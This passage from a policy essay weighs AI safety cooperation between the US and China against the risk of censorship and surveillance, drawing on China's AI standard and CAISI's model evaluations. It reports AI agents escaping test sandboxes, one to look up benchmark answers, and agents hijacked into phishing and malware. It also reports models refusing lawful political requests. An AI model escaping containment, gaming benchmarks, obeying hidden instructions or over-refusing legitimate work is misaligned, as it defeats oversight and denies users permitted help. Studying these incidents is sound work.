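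However, a classifier built for another purpose does not automatically respond to politics. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) found that Meta's Llama 3.1 model was quite sensitive to political context, while PromptGuard, Meta's classifier for detecting attacks on models, was not.

### The Chinese standard beside a weapons classifier

China's national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, combines several of these safeguards. Providers must sample each source of training data, reject any source if more than 5 percent of its sample is "illegal and unhealthy", and then filter the data from the remaining sources. At least 90 percent of the finished model's sampled outputs must be free of all 31 listed risks.

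An appendix explains how to test this. The question bank must contain at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 on each of the others. The provider must update it at least monthly. Two more banks, of at least 500 questions each, test refusals, and testers draw at least 300 questions from each. The model should refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it is supposed to refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it is supposed to answer. The provider must also keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords and update it at least weekly.

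The 90 percent rule is in the standard's main text, but the refusal rates and question banks are in an appendix marked "for reference". CEIAS nevertheless describes the tests as part of the approval process for a public launch. It adds that companies probably write the harmless questions themselves, so a model could pass while refusing many reasonable questions on sensitive subjects. The China Media Project examined sample questions marketed as a supplement to the standard, which treat human rights advocacy as a possible threat to state power and Taiwan's democratisation as "undermining national unity".

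| | Chinese standard | Anthropic's 2025 classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | 31 risks, from subversion to unreliable answers | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Blocking | At least 95% of questions the model should refuse | 95.6% of test prompts designed to get around safeguards |
| Wrongful refusals | At most 5% of questions the model should answer | 0.38 percentage points more refusals of ordinary traffic |
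| Running cost | No figure given | 23.7% more computing |
| Updates | Questions monthly, keywords weekly | Whenever the company changes its list |

The two rates of wrongful refusal are not directly comparable, because the Chinese test uses questions on subjects where mistakes are likely, such as China's political system, while most of Anthropic's ordinary traffic is unrelated to weapons.

A weapons rule would give a government the software for censorship but not the people needed for the weekly keyword updates. The chemistry of nerve agents hardly changes from one week to the next, but a scandal can make an official's name sensitive overnight, so political censorship needs people who follow the news and know what the authorities want. The Chinese standard requires enough monitoring staff for the size of the service, and their duties include keeping up with national policies.

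### Monitoring accounts, checking identities and reporting users

A classifier that sees one message at a time can miss someone who spreads a weapons project over many innocent-looking questions. To catch this, a company has to store conversations and look for patterns across them. A program flags suspicious accounts, and employees review them and decide which to close. The company could use the same system to find dissidents by changing only the patterns it searches for.

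Monitoring AI users can also expose surveillance. In October 2025, OpenAI reported banning accounts, apparently linked to Chinese government bodies, that had asked ChatGPT for help designing surveillance tools, including one to track Uyghurs. But OpenAI could discover this only because it could examine what its users had written.

Identity checks are less intrusive if few people need them. A company could ask for proof of identity and employment only from users who want help with restricted biology, and leave everyone else anonymous. A university could vouch for a researcher without giving the AI company a name. But if every user has to register, the company or the police can trace any political question to a person. China's Cybersecurity Law has required real-name registration for many online services since 2017.

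Reports to the authorities put users most directly at risk because they give the police a suspect's name, along with the account's details and messages. A government that treats political speech as a crime can use the same reporting system to police it. In 2004 the Chinese journalist Shi Tao used a Yahoo account to send a foreign website the government's instructions on covering the fifteenth anniversary of the Tiananmen crackdown. Yahoo gave the authorities information about the account, and a court sentenced Shi to ten years in prison. China's 2023 rules on generative AI already require companies to report users who engage in illegal activity.

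Monitoring and reporting deserve the most caution of these safeguards, because a wrongful report can send someone to prison, while a wrongful refusal denies them an answer they may be able to find elsewhere.

### How often models refuse political questions

| Test | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Refused lawful political requests about China, asked in English (Liu and colleagues) | 86% | 23% |
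| Refused the same requests about a foreign democracy (Liu and colleagues) | 24% | 0% |

American models also refused more often when the subject was China, so this pattern is not unique to Chinese companies' models. The American models may treat organising people in China as dangerous for the user, though Liu and colleagues did not test that explanation. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* found that both Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek R1 refused political content with negligible malicious intent, and that the country involved had no effect on refusals. Liu and colleagues' result is stronger evidence on the effect of the country, because they changed only the place names and the word for the government in each request.

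Liu and colleagues also found that Chinese models refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express opinions. Even when the requests supported the government, the models refused 54 percent of those to mobilise people, compared with 24 percent of those to express support. Earlier research found a similar pattern on Chinese social media, where censors concentrated on posts that could lead people to organise.

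Counting refusals can understate censorship. When Liu and colleagues repeated their test in Chinese, the models avoided helping without openly refusing in 23 percent of political answers, and in 2 percent in English. CEIAS asked four Chinese models about 37 countries and territories and counted answers in which material about China had substantially displaced the subject. On the ten most affected topics, this happened in 24 percent of answers in English and 59 percent in Mandarin. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 percent of Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7 percent in English.

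None of these tests proves that Chinese regulation caused the refusals, though Pan and Xu offer some suggestive evidence. The Chinese model that refused least in their test, ChatGLM, came out before the 2023 rules took effect, and the gap between Chinese and other models was much smaller on less sensitive subjects. But ChatGLM also came from an academic project, which may explain why it refused less.

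A company can build extensive political controls without providing much protection against misuse. NIST, the American standards agency that includes CAISI, found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Party narratives as American models did. Yet when testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The political controls may not be very strong either. When Liu and colleagues reworded political requests that the Chinese models had first refused in English, the models complied with about three-quarters of them.

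### Would an international duty to filter help censors?

Critics of such a duty have good historical evidence that filters spread to new subjects. In November 2012 Russia introduced a register for blocking websites with child abuse images, drug information and instructions for suicide. A later law let prosecutors order the blocking of calls to join unauthorised protests, and in March 2014 the authorities used it to block several opposition news sites and Alexei Navalny's blog. This can happen in democracies too. The British company BT built a system in 2004 to block child abuse images, and in 2011 a court ordered BT to use it against a site that helped people find pirated films.

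The same worry stopped at least one filter. In 2021 Apple announced that it would check photos on users' phones against a list of known child abuse images. Privacy groups objected that governments could demand additions to the list. Apple promised to refuse such demands but abandoned the plan in December 2022.

Governments can also use foreign rules to make censorship look respectable. In 2017, soon after Germany passed a law requiring large platforms to remove illegal posts quickly, Russian legislators introduced a similar bill and cited the German law. Censors could use a treaty duty to "filter dangerous content" in the same way, as they might have used the spam article in Dubai.

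Supporters of safeguards can reply that China already has everything it needs for censorship and surveillance. Its companies have keyword libraries, political classifiers, monitoring staff and real-name accounts, and the regulator checks their work. DeepSeek's results show that this system developed without strong protection against weapons misuse. Adding questions about nerve agents to the question bank would give Chinese censors almost no new ability and might make Chinese models safer.

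I find this reply convincing for China but less so for governments that do not yet have such systems. A treaty could give them a reason to require classifiers and logs from every AI company in their market, and later to extend these to other subjects. They can already buy content filters from private suppliers, but a treaty would make it harder for companies and courts to object. The reply also does not address the problem of respectability, which affects China too.

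How much a safeguard helps a censor depends on the records and controls it creates. Training a model without certain biology papers gives officials no record of anyone's questions. A classifier can also work without storing the messages it checks, but officials can use it to block new subjects. Account monitoring creates a searchable record of what people have asked. The case for mandatory filtering is therefore much weaker when the mandate includes keeping records of everyone.

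### Measures that involve no speech

Some safeguards don't require reading what users write. A developer can protect a model's parameters from theft by limiting which employees can reach them, requiring two people to approve any copy, and capping how much data can leave the servers. A model the size of Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would take up about 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter. A thief who could send out only one megabyte a second without setting off an alarm would need about 32 days to copy it. The developer can enforce the cap by measuring how much data leaves, without looking at anyone's prompts. These safeguards do involve watching employees, and a government could misuse background checks to exclude people for their politics, but ordinary users would not be affected.

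Developers can also contain AI agents by limiting which machines and accounts they can use. Constantin recounts that Kimi K3 escaped a restricted test environment in August 2026 and looked up a benchmark's answers online. Stronger network controls could block such an escape without anyone having to judge the model's opinions. Outside the AI industry, companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of known pathogens. They may need to identify the customer, but they do not need to read the customer's conversations.

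These measures cannot replace all the others. Protecting parameters does nothing once a developer has published them, as Moonshot promised to do with K3.1 Pro by November 4. After publication, a company cannot monitor people who run their own copies, and those users can remove its classifiers or try to train away the model's refusals. Removing dangerous training data is harder to reverse, but the model still solved 81 percent of the hacking tasks on Moonshot's own test after this was done.

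## Have governments kept safety work apart from content politics at home?

Governments that might leave speech out of an AI agreement have already had to decide whether to leave it out of their own safety work. Britain has given safety testing and speech regulation to different bodies. The American testing centre scored Chinese models on both security and propaganda in 2025, but its 2026 reports on new models left propaganda out. The EU wrote a separate chapter on safety, but the same department enforces its AI rules and the platform rules that Washington calls censorship. China has researchers who specialise in catastrophic risks, but its main AI regulator is also its internet censor.

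### Britain's renamed institute

Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025. In *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government promised that the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". In the same announcement, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start.

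If they were right, the new name changed little. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that other parts of the department were dealing with bias, for instance through a competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. Critics thought the change went further. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes objectors including Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI.

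The timing suggests a political motive. US Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that week not to be too risk-averse about AI, and Fortune (2025) described Kyle's message as very similar. On the day of the renaming, Vance told the Munich conference that European governments, including Britain's, were suppressing speech. Leaving speech out of the institute's remit gave the US government one less thing to object to. The separation could still be real even if it was made for diplomatic reasons, and the institute's later work is better evidence of whether it is than the timing.

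Most of that work has stayed within the new remit. The institute published its self-replication benchmark two months after the renaming, so it was still studying dangers that come from the systems themselves, although the Center for AI Policy's account implied that it had stopped. Kyle's letter had also named such dangers. When people used Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to produce sexualised images of real people in January 2026, it was the communications regulator, Ofcom, that opened an investigation into X.

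Political content did return as a research subject. In 2025, researchers at the institute and several universities published an experiment with almost 77,000 British adults, many of whom discussed political issues with AI models. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. To find this, the researchers had to check large numbers of political claims. They did not recommend which opinions a model should express, but the experiment shows how a body that avoids the subject of "freedom of speech" can still end up judging political statements.

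The ministers' language was also political. In a statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) called on the "democratic world" to stay ahead in AI and protect values such as freedom and openness. A Chinese official could fairly conclude that speech was still among Britain's reasons for testing AI, even though the institute's tests no longer covered it.

The narrow remit has made it easier for Britain to work with a government that disagrees with it about speech. In August 2025, the US State Department's annual human rights report criticised British restrictions on expression. In July 2026, the two countries' testing bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly examined a Chinese model, Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a company network in which the model completed 17 of 32 steps on average,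 compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. The two governments did not have to agree on British speech law or on what Kimi should say about politics. However, Britain and the United States are close allies, so their cooperation is only modest evidence about what rivals could do.

### Neutrality as a condition of sale

The US government regulates the politics of AI models mainly through its own purchasing. President Trump's order of July 23, 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), tells agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" means giving accurate answers and noting uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers do not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

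The order names one ideology, "diversity, equity, and inclusion", and calls it an "existential threat to reliable AI". Its examples include an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures. A contractor that breaks the terms and fails to correct the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for its model's removal.

The order is much weaker than Chinese content control. It states that the government should hesitate to regulate private AI models, and a company can sell any chatbot to other customers. A vendor can also satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing its test results or the instructions it gives the model. Hickok (2026) objects that the guidance lets vendors evaluate themselves. But large developers usually prefer to maintain one model, so a condition of federal sales could affect the models other customers get. Chinese officials could also cite the order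 when Americans say that governments should not decide what political content a model produces.

The budget director's guidance separates neutrality from safety testing in one respect. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) exempts agencies that develop testing methods for general use, including ways of attacking a model to find its weaknesses, so the testing centre's ordinary work on weapons or hacking does not have to follow the two principles.

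But an agency that wants more information from a vendor may ask which outputs its safety filters restrict, and what it changed to comply with any foreign government's regulations. The first question covers filters for both nerve agents and opinions. The second covers Chinese censorship, but also any safeguard a company added to satisfy the EU's rules on catastrophic risk. An honest answer would do no harm by itself, but if an agency treated every such change as a sign of ideological bias, companies would have a reason to avoid safeguards that foreign governments also require.

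In March 2026, the federal testing centre agreed to help evaluate models on a government purchasing platform, according to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science*. If agencies using the platform asked the centre to test for neutrality as well as security, the same staff would do both.

### Security and propaganda in the DeepSeek evaluation

The centre, CAISI, had already combined the two subjects in its work on Chinese models. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told it to study how far such models followed Communist Party talking points and censorship. That September, CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* presents the security and censorship results together as possible risks to US national security.

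One of the security tests measured agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads during a task. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow the malicious instructions than agents built on leading American models. In a simulated office, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords, all of which testers could count without making political judgments.

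The censorship test used 190 open-ended questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. DeepSeek's models produced misleading Party narratives four times as often as the American ones, but the rates were low. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives 5 percent for DeepSeek V3.1 in English and 12 percent in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the American models.

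Scoring this test meant deciding which Party claims were misleading. That is easy when a model invents a career for Liu Xiaobo, but harder when the question is about Taiwan's status. The finding may well be right, and useful to an American company choosing a model, but including it in the evaluation gave Chinese readers a reason to dismiss the security findings. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick gave them another when he said the report showed "American AI dominates". Supporters of the evaluation also combined the two subjects. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quotes one who said the evaluation confirmed that Chinese models were both easier to subvert and more likely to push Party narratives.

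### Later evaluations left politics out

| Model and publication date | Security and safeguards | Political content |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | Hacking ability, agent hijacking and attempts to get around safeguards | Party narratives |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Hacking ability | Party talking points in four languages |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | Hacking ability | None |
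| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Hacking ability, agent hijacking, and safeguards on hacking and biology | None |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 (with Britain) | Hacking ability and safeguards | None |

In December 2025, CAISI was still measuring political content. It found Kimi K2 Thinking about as censored in Chinese as DeepSeek R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model it had tested, but only minimally censored in Spanish and Arabic. The next report, on DeepSeek V4 Pro, covered only capability and cost (CAISI, 2026). Because it left out tests of safeguards as well as politics, it is weak evidence of whether the centre had changed its approach.

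CAISI's July report, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), is better evidence. It evaluates a model from a Beijing company and covers nearly the same topics as the first DeepSeek evaluation, except for the Party narratives. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried worked on the model. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused any of ten practical tasks in developing attacks on software. It answered fewer sensitive biology questions than other Chinese models, though many more than American ones. A Chinese developer could use these findings to improve its safeguards without accepting an American view of Taiwan.

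The centre can therefore test for dangerous abilities without testing for propaganda. It is unclear whether it has adopted this as a policy. The omission began shortly before Trump's May 2026 visit to Beijing, but the timing alone does not show that diplomacy caused it. Under the Action Plan, the centre was to publish its censorship results only "as appropriate", so it may have continued the tests privately.

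Some members of Congress want the political tests back. In August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick that the missing results left a "critical gap" and asked whether the centre would test future Chinese models for propaganda. A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) put more weight on other dangers. Its five headline findings concern the spread of Chinese models in the American economy, their low cost, the copying of American models, Beijing's strategy, and behaviour that ordinary tests may miss; none mentions censorship.

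The government also doesn't need its safety centre to do this work. In October, *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) reported how Chinese, American and other models answered hundreds of political questions from a private testing company. Some Chinese models criticised their government freely, and a newer GLM model said outright that China violates human rights. The scoring counted an answer as leaning towards China if, among other things, it described the Chinese government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective". A private company can choose that standard and let customers judge it, but a government centre that used it while negotiating with Beijing over pathogens would have more trouble persuading Chinese officials that its other tests were neutral.

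The centre has little independence to protect a narrow remit, and the White House could tell it to start scoring propaganda again as easily as it did in 2025. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, reported a June order to stop publishing reports on leading models, although the GLM and Kimi K3 assessments still appeared in July. By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) adds that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

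Other American testing is more firmly separated from speech. According to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Energy Department's nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting since April 2024 to see whether they can help with nuclear and radiological weapons. An executive order in June 2026 created a second classified process, in which developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access before release to test their models' hacking ability. The order does not focus on misinformation or bias. The agencies involved specialise in weapons or computer security and have no obvious reason to study chatbots' politics. But the hacking benchmark is classified, so a foreign government cannot check what it contains.

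### A separate chapter in Europe

In July 2025 the European Commission published the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in three chapters: transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The first two apply to all developers of these models, and the third applies only to those whose models pose systemic risk. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said other parts of the code would harm innovation and the copyright rules went too far. Meta refused to sign any of it.

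Because the code had separate chapters, xAI could sign the one on safety and reject those on transparency and copyright. It still had to comply with the AI Act's duties in those two areas, but it could choose another way to show that it did. This is a useful precedent for a treaty with optional parts. It is weaker evidence that safety can be kept apart from speech, because neither of the rejected chapters regulates political opinions. The safety chapter comes closer, since it requires developers to assess harmful manipulation.

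The EU's speech rules are mostly in another law, the Digital Services Act, but the same Commission department enforces both laws on the largest companies. American officials have also tended to group European digital rules into a single complaint. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered unfair to American companies.

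The quarrel worsened on December 5, 2025, when the Commission fined X €120 million for misleading users with its blue check marks, keeping inadequate records of advertisements and obstructing researchers' access to data. None of these violations depended on the opinions posted on X, but Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the fine an attack on the American people. Eleven days later, the US trade representative threatened to retaliate against European service companies and named the AI developer Mistral among them. The State Department then barred five Europeans from the United States over what it called censorship. One was Thierry Breton, who as a commissioner had been responsible for both the Digital Services Act and the AI Act.

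In January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation into Grok's sexualised images under the Digital Services Act. The Commission could not yet have used the AI Act's powers over general-purpose models, which began that August. A company that has signed a safety chapter may therefore still face a dispute with the same officials over the same chatbot's content.

It is harder to tell how the quarrel affected AI enforcement. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, by up to 16 months. Washington had been pressing Brussels to loosen its digital rules, but large European companies had also asked for a delay, so American pressure alone does not explain the proposal. The proposal did not change the August 2, 2026 start date for enforcement against developers of the most capable models. The part of the law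 closest to a narrow agreement on catastrophic risks therefore kept its timetable through the worst of the dispute over speech, perhaps because the safety duties had drawn less opposition or affected fewer companies.

### Chinese researchers and the Chinese regulator

The Cyberspace Administration of China registers chatbots before their public launch. It operates as one office with a Communist Party body responsible for internet policy, and its directors have usually also been deputy heads of the Party's propaganda department. Developers therefore deal with the same regulator on subversion, discrimination and unreliable answers. If Beijing added a registration test for whether a chatbot helps users make nerve agents, that regulator would probably run it.

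This arrangement also covers the documents on catastrophic risk. The committee that published Framework 2.0, which warns about weapons and loss of control, works under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance. Framework 2.0 names those dangers separately from forbidden political content, which was a real change in the text, but it did not create a separate agency to deal with them.

Some Chinese institutions study frontier risks without also being responsible for censoring chatbots. In February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit, Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that presents itself as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Its members include Tsinghua University and CAICT, the state-linked think tank whose safety benchmark had once classified hazardous chemicals as content. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research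 institute, conducted the hazardous-biology and chemistry tests in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. Researchers at these institutions can discuss weapons uplift with foreign colleagues.

They cannot, however, keep a dangerous model off the market. The Asia Society lists eight ministries, security services and other state bodies with an interest in the subject, alongside technical networks such as the association, and finds that Beijing still lacks a "clearly empowered" evaluator of frontier risks. It sees a similar gap between expertise and authority in Washington, where CAISI can test a model but cannot stop its release. In China, the gap also separates safety work from speech regulation, because the specialists in catastrophic risk have little authority and the regulator with authority over chatbots is responsible for political content. American and Chinese researchers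 could agree on a test of whether a model helps users make nerve agents, but to make every Chinese developer run it, Beijing would have to rely on the Cyberspace Administration or give the power to another body.

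## Should speech and surveillance be left out of the talks?

Governments can test a model for dangerous abilities without judging its politics, but whether they should leave politics out of talks with China is a separate question. The main argument for leaving it out is that the two sides are not going to agree about censorship, while both want to prevent weapons misuse and runaway systems. Critics object that Beijing cannot make credible promises and that AI could make its dictatorship permanent. These objections can be enough to reject some versions of an agreement limited to those dangers. The critics' other worries, about vocabulary, legitimacy and neglected abuses, mainly limit how negotiators should word and present such an agreement.

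### The case for a short agenda

Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, argued for a short agenda in September 2026, just before Xi's visit to Washington. Kimmel thinks the two sides "will never agree" on censorship, so the US should develop countermeasures at home and promote American AI abroad. Kimmel would also keep export controls in the economic talks, where officials already discuss them. That would still leave a range of dangers to both countries to discuss.

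Kimmel polled 13 people to find the most promising topics for a government dialogue. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other six worked on AI safety or in unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts. They rated 12 topics from 1 to 5 on feasibility (the chance that a government dialogue would make meaningful progress) and value (the topic's importance in reducing serious risks from advanced AI).

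Four topics led on the combined ratings:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats from current or near-future models
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks specific to non-state actors
- nuclear risk

Both groups thought cooperation was valuable, but the former officials were less hopeful about nearly every topic. Only two topics, nuclear risk and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software, got feasibility ratings above 50 percent from them. So people who had negotiated with Beijing doubted that talks would make progress even on biological weapons. Leaving speech out may remove one obstacle, but the remaining subjects would still be difficult.

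Kimmel found the participants through professional contacts and referrals, so the poll shows what a small, well-informed circle thinks. The claim that the two sides will never agree on censorship is Kimmel's own judgement. It fits the bargaining argument that a demand Beijing would find very hard to accept can prevent a deal both sides want.

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose a more modest step than an agreement: regular meetings where technical experts from both governments would compare how they test models and reduce risks. The initial list of topics would cover cyberattacks, weapons, and errors that could cause catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure. The talks would exclude export controls, limits on open-source models, and Chinese access to American models. They do not list speech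 among the exclusions, but none of their proposed topics requires the experts to discuss it.

MacCarthy and Schonander take the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Suppose a Chinese laboratory explains how it tests whether a model helps novices handle pathogens. An American laboratory could adopt the method because it works, without waiting for China to do anything in return. MacCarthy and Schonander interpret the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons similarly. In their view, each government already wanted people to control the decision to use these weapons, so the negotiators only had to settle when and how to announce it.

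When two countries exchange information without making promises, neither has much reason to bring up speech, because there are no concessions to trade. Such an exchange also cannot restrain a developer who ignores safety advice. Castro (2025), in *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*, accepts that limit, arguing that the two countries can share the science of AI safety without shared rules or harmonised laws. Former officials told Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that talks also give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities.

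### Sovereignty and "ideological lines"

Chinese officials also want to keep political differences out of AI cooperation, but in a broader sense. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, asserts that all countries have equal rights to develop AI, whatever their social system, and opposes "drawing ideological lines" to obstruct other countries. Beijing Review (2026), a state magazine, urges the two sides to "seek common ground while shelving differences" and to respect each other's sovereignty.

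Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, names two levels of concern about AI safety in China, current applications and future risks, and counts geopolitical interference as a third (Fu, 2025, *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*). In July 2026, Xi Jinping called on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*).

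There is a good argument for leaving speech and surveillance out of the talks. If a country had to meet a political standard before it could join work on pathogens, the work would exclude China, one of the two leading developers of AI. Chinese scholars also want a say in the standards. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, quoted in AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, writes that China would not accept "being folded passively" into assessment frameworks that Washington defined alone. An American test that scored Chinese models for Party narratives would be an obvious example of such a framework.

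But China's position includes speech. The 2023 initiative also tells AI suppliers to obey the laws of the countries they serve, and opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' "social systems and social order". If a treaty copied that language, Beijing could cite it against a foreign chatbot that answered questions about Tiananmen. An American negotiator who agreed to "respect sovereignty" in these terms would make a concession on speech while appearing to avoid the subject.

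Some Chinese proposals for practical cooperation raise the same difficulty. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) considers misuse by non-state actors the clearest opportunity for early cooperation, which would include coordinated responses to AI-generated disinformation and deepfakes. Cai suggests sharing methods for detecting deepfakes and tracing where content came from. Experts can often tell whether a video is synthetic without judging its politics, but identifying disinformation requires deciding which claims are false.

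Chen Qi of Tsinghua University told People's Daily Online (2026) that AI technologies are "inherently politically sensitive" because they are closely tied to social values. Chen still wanted the two countries to cooperate in non-sensitive areas. To find such areas, the Americans would have to leave out censorship, and the Chinese would have to leave out disinformation and respect for social systems.

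### When "safety" puts the regime first

Alex Colville of the China Media Project warns that when Chinese companies talk about safety, Western researchers assume the companies share their concerns. In 2025 he asked three Chinese models to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and instead described the government's efforts to preserve ethnic cultures. Alibaba's Qwen3 named some, but added official initiatives and advice about staying within "national unity". Zhipu regularly sends people to international meetings on AI safety, but its model also denied that Taiwan had gone through a "democratization process".

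Colville concludes that some of what the Chinese state calls safety is "fundamentally unsafe" by the standards of freer societies. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes that "controllable," another term in Chinese AI policy, can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Kimmel concedes that an agreement means little if the parties define its terms differently.

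The best reply is that a company can serve the censors and also help with a real accident. Xiao describes an incident in which an OpenAI agent, during testing, reportedly escaped into an environment belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An open-source model from Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, helped contain the agent, and what that model would have said about Taiwan made no difference to the containment.

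There is also some evidence that Chinese leaders mean more than political control. Arcesati says Xi's July speech contains his first known reference to loss of control specific to AI, though she doubts that Chinese leaders share the international safety community's worry about systems pursuing the wrong goals. Colville himself thinks scientists and policymakers are right to seek dialogue on catastrophic risks.

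Colville's criticism is a sound objection to a general promise to "cooperate on AI safety", but not to a duty to report an AI system that has copied itself to machines abroad. Negotiators can answer it by keeping the words "safe", "secure" and "controllable" out of the operative clauses.

### Legitimacy for the censors

A signing ceremony would present Chinese officials as responsible guardians of AI, including some who censor it. The Human Rights Foundation, an American group, does not oppose all cooperation, but it insists in HRF's *Asia-Pacific (China)* (2026) that guardrails "cannot come at the expense of ignoring the CCP's censorship, surveillance, and repression". (CCP stands for Chinese Communist Party.)

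In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, the human rights researcher Yaqiu Wang (2026) describes the censorship of Lao Dongyan, a Tsinghua law professor who had criticised facial recognition in Beijing's subway. After Lao warned that a proposed national cyber ID would greatly expand state control, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account. Wang argues that if American negotiators treat Beijing's priorities as the whole of China's concerns about AI, they risk "reinforcing the very system that suppresses those voices".

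Beijing seeks status through this diplomacy. Wong (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, points out that setting standards can strengthen a country's technological lead. China also sometimes gets political support in the same documents. Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, quotes a China-Africa action plan in which the African side affirms the one-China principle and offers "firm support" on China's core interests.

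Americans have argued over whether just inviting Chinese experts confers legitimacy. In April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders included two Chinese academics in a Capitol Hill discussion of AI risk. Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* records the criticism that followed. A Washington Post editorial called his idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy, and Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat was letting any other nation set the global standard. Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) reports Sanders's reply that if Trump could sit down with Xi, scientists could sit down with each other. Five months later Bessent led the American side in the official dialogue.

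Sanders's reply is only partly convincing, because presidents can lend legitimacy too. A stronger reply is that refusing to discuss pathogens would not have restored Lao's account. Wang also considers some cooperation necessary because of the possible catastrophes. How much legitimacy the talks lend depends largely on what the parties sign and how they describe it. A technical memorandum on incident reports is less useful to a propagandist than a declaration praising each country's approach to AI.

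Drafters should therefore refuse any endorsement of a party's governance. An AI agreement doesn't need a phrase like "respecting diverse governance models", which, according to DigiChina, is the subject of a section in an initiative on AI agents that China's internet regulator published in July.

States also don't have to treat every mention of rights as fatal to the talks. Siddiqui and colleagues note that the United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which recognised risks to human rights and privacy as well as catastrophic harm. The declaration was non-binding, and China could sign it without changing its censorship. But it shows that the United States can get China to sign a text about AI dangers without agreeing to leave out rights entirely.

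### Promises without a free press

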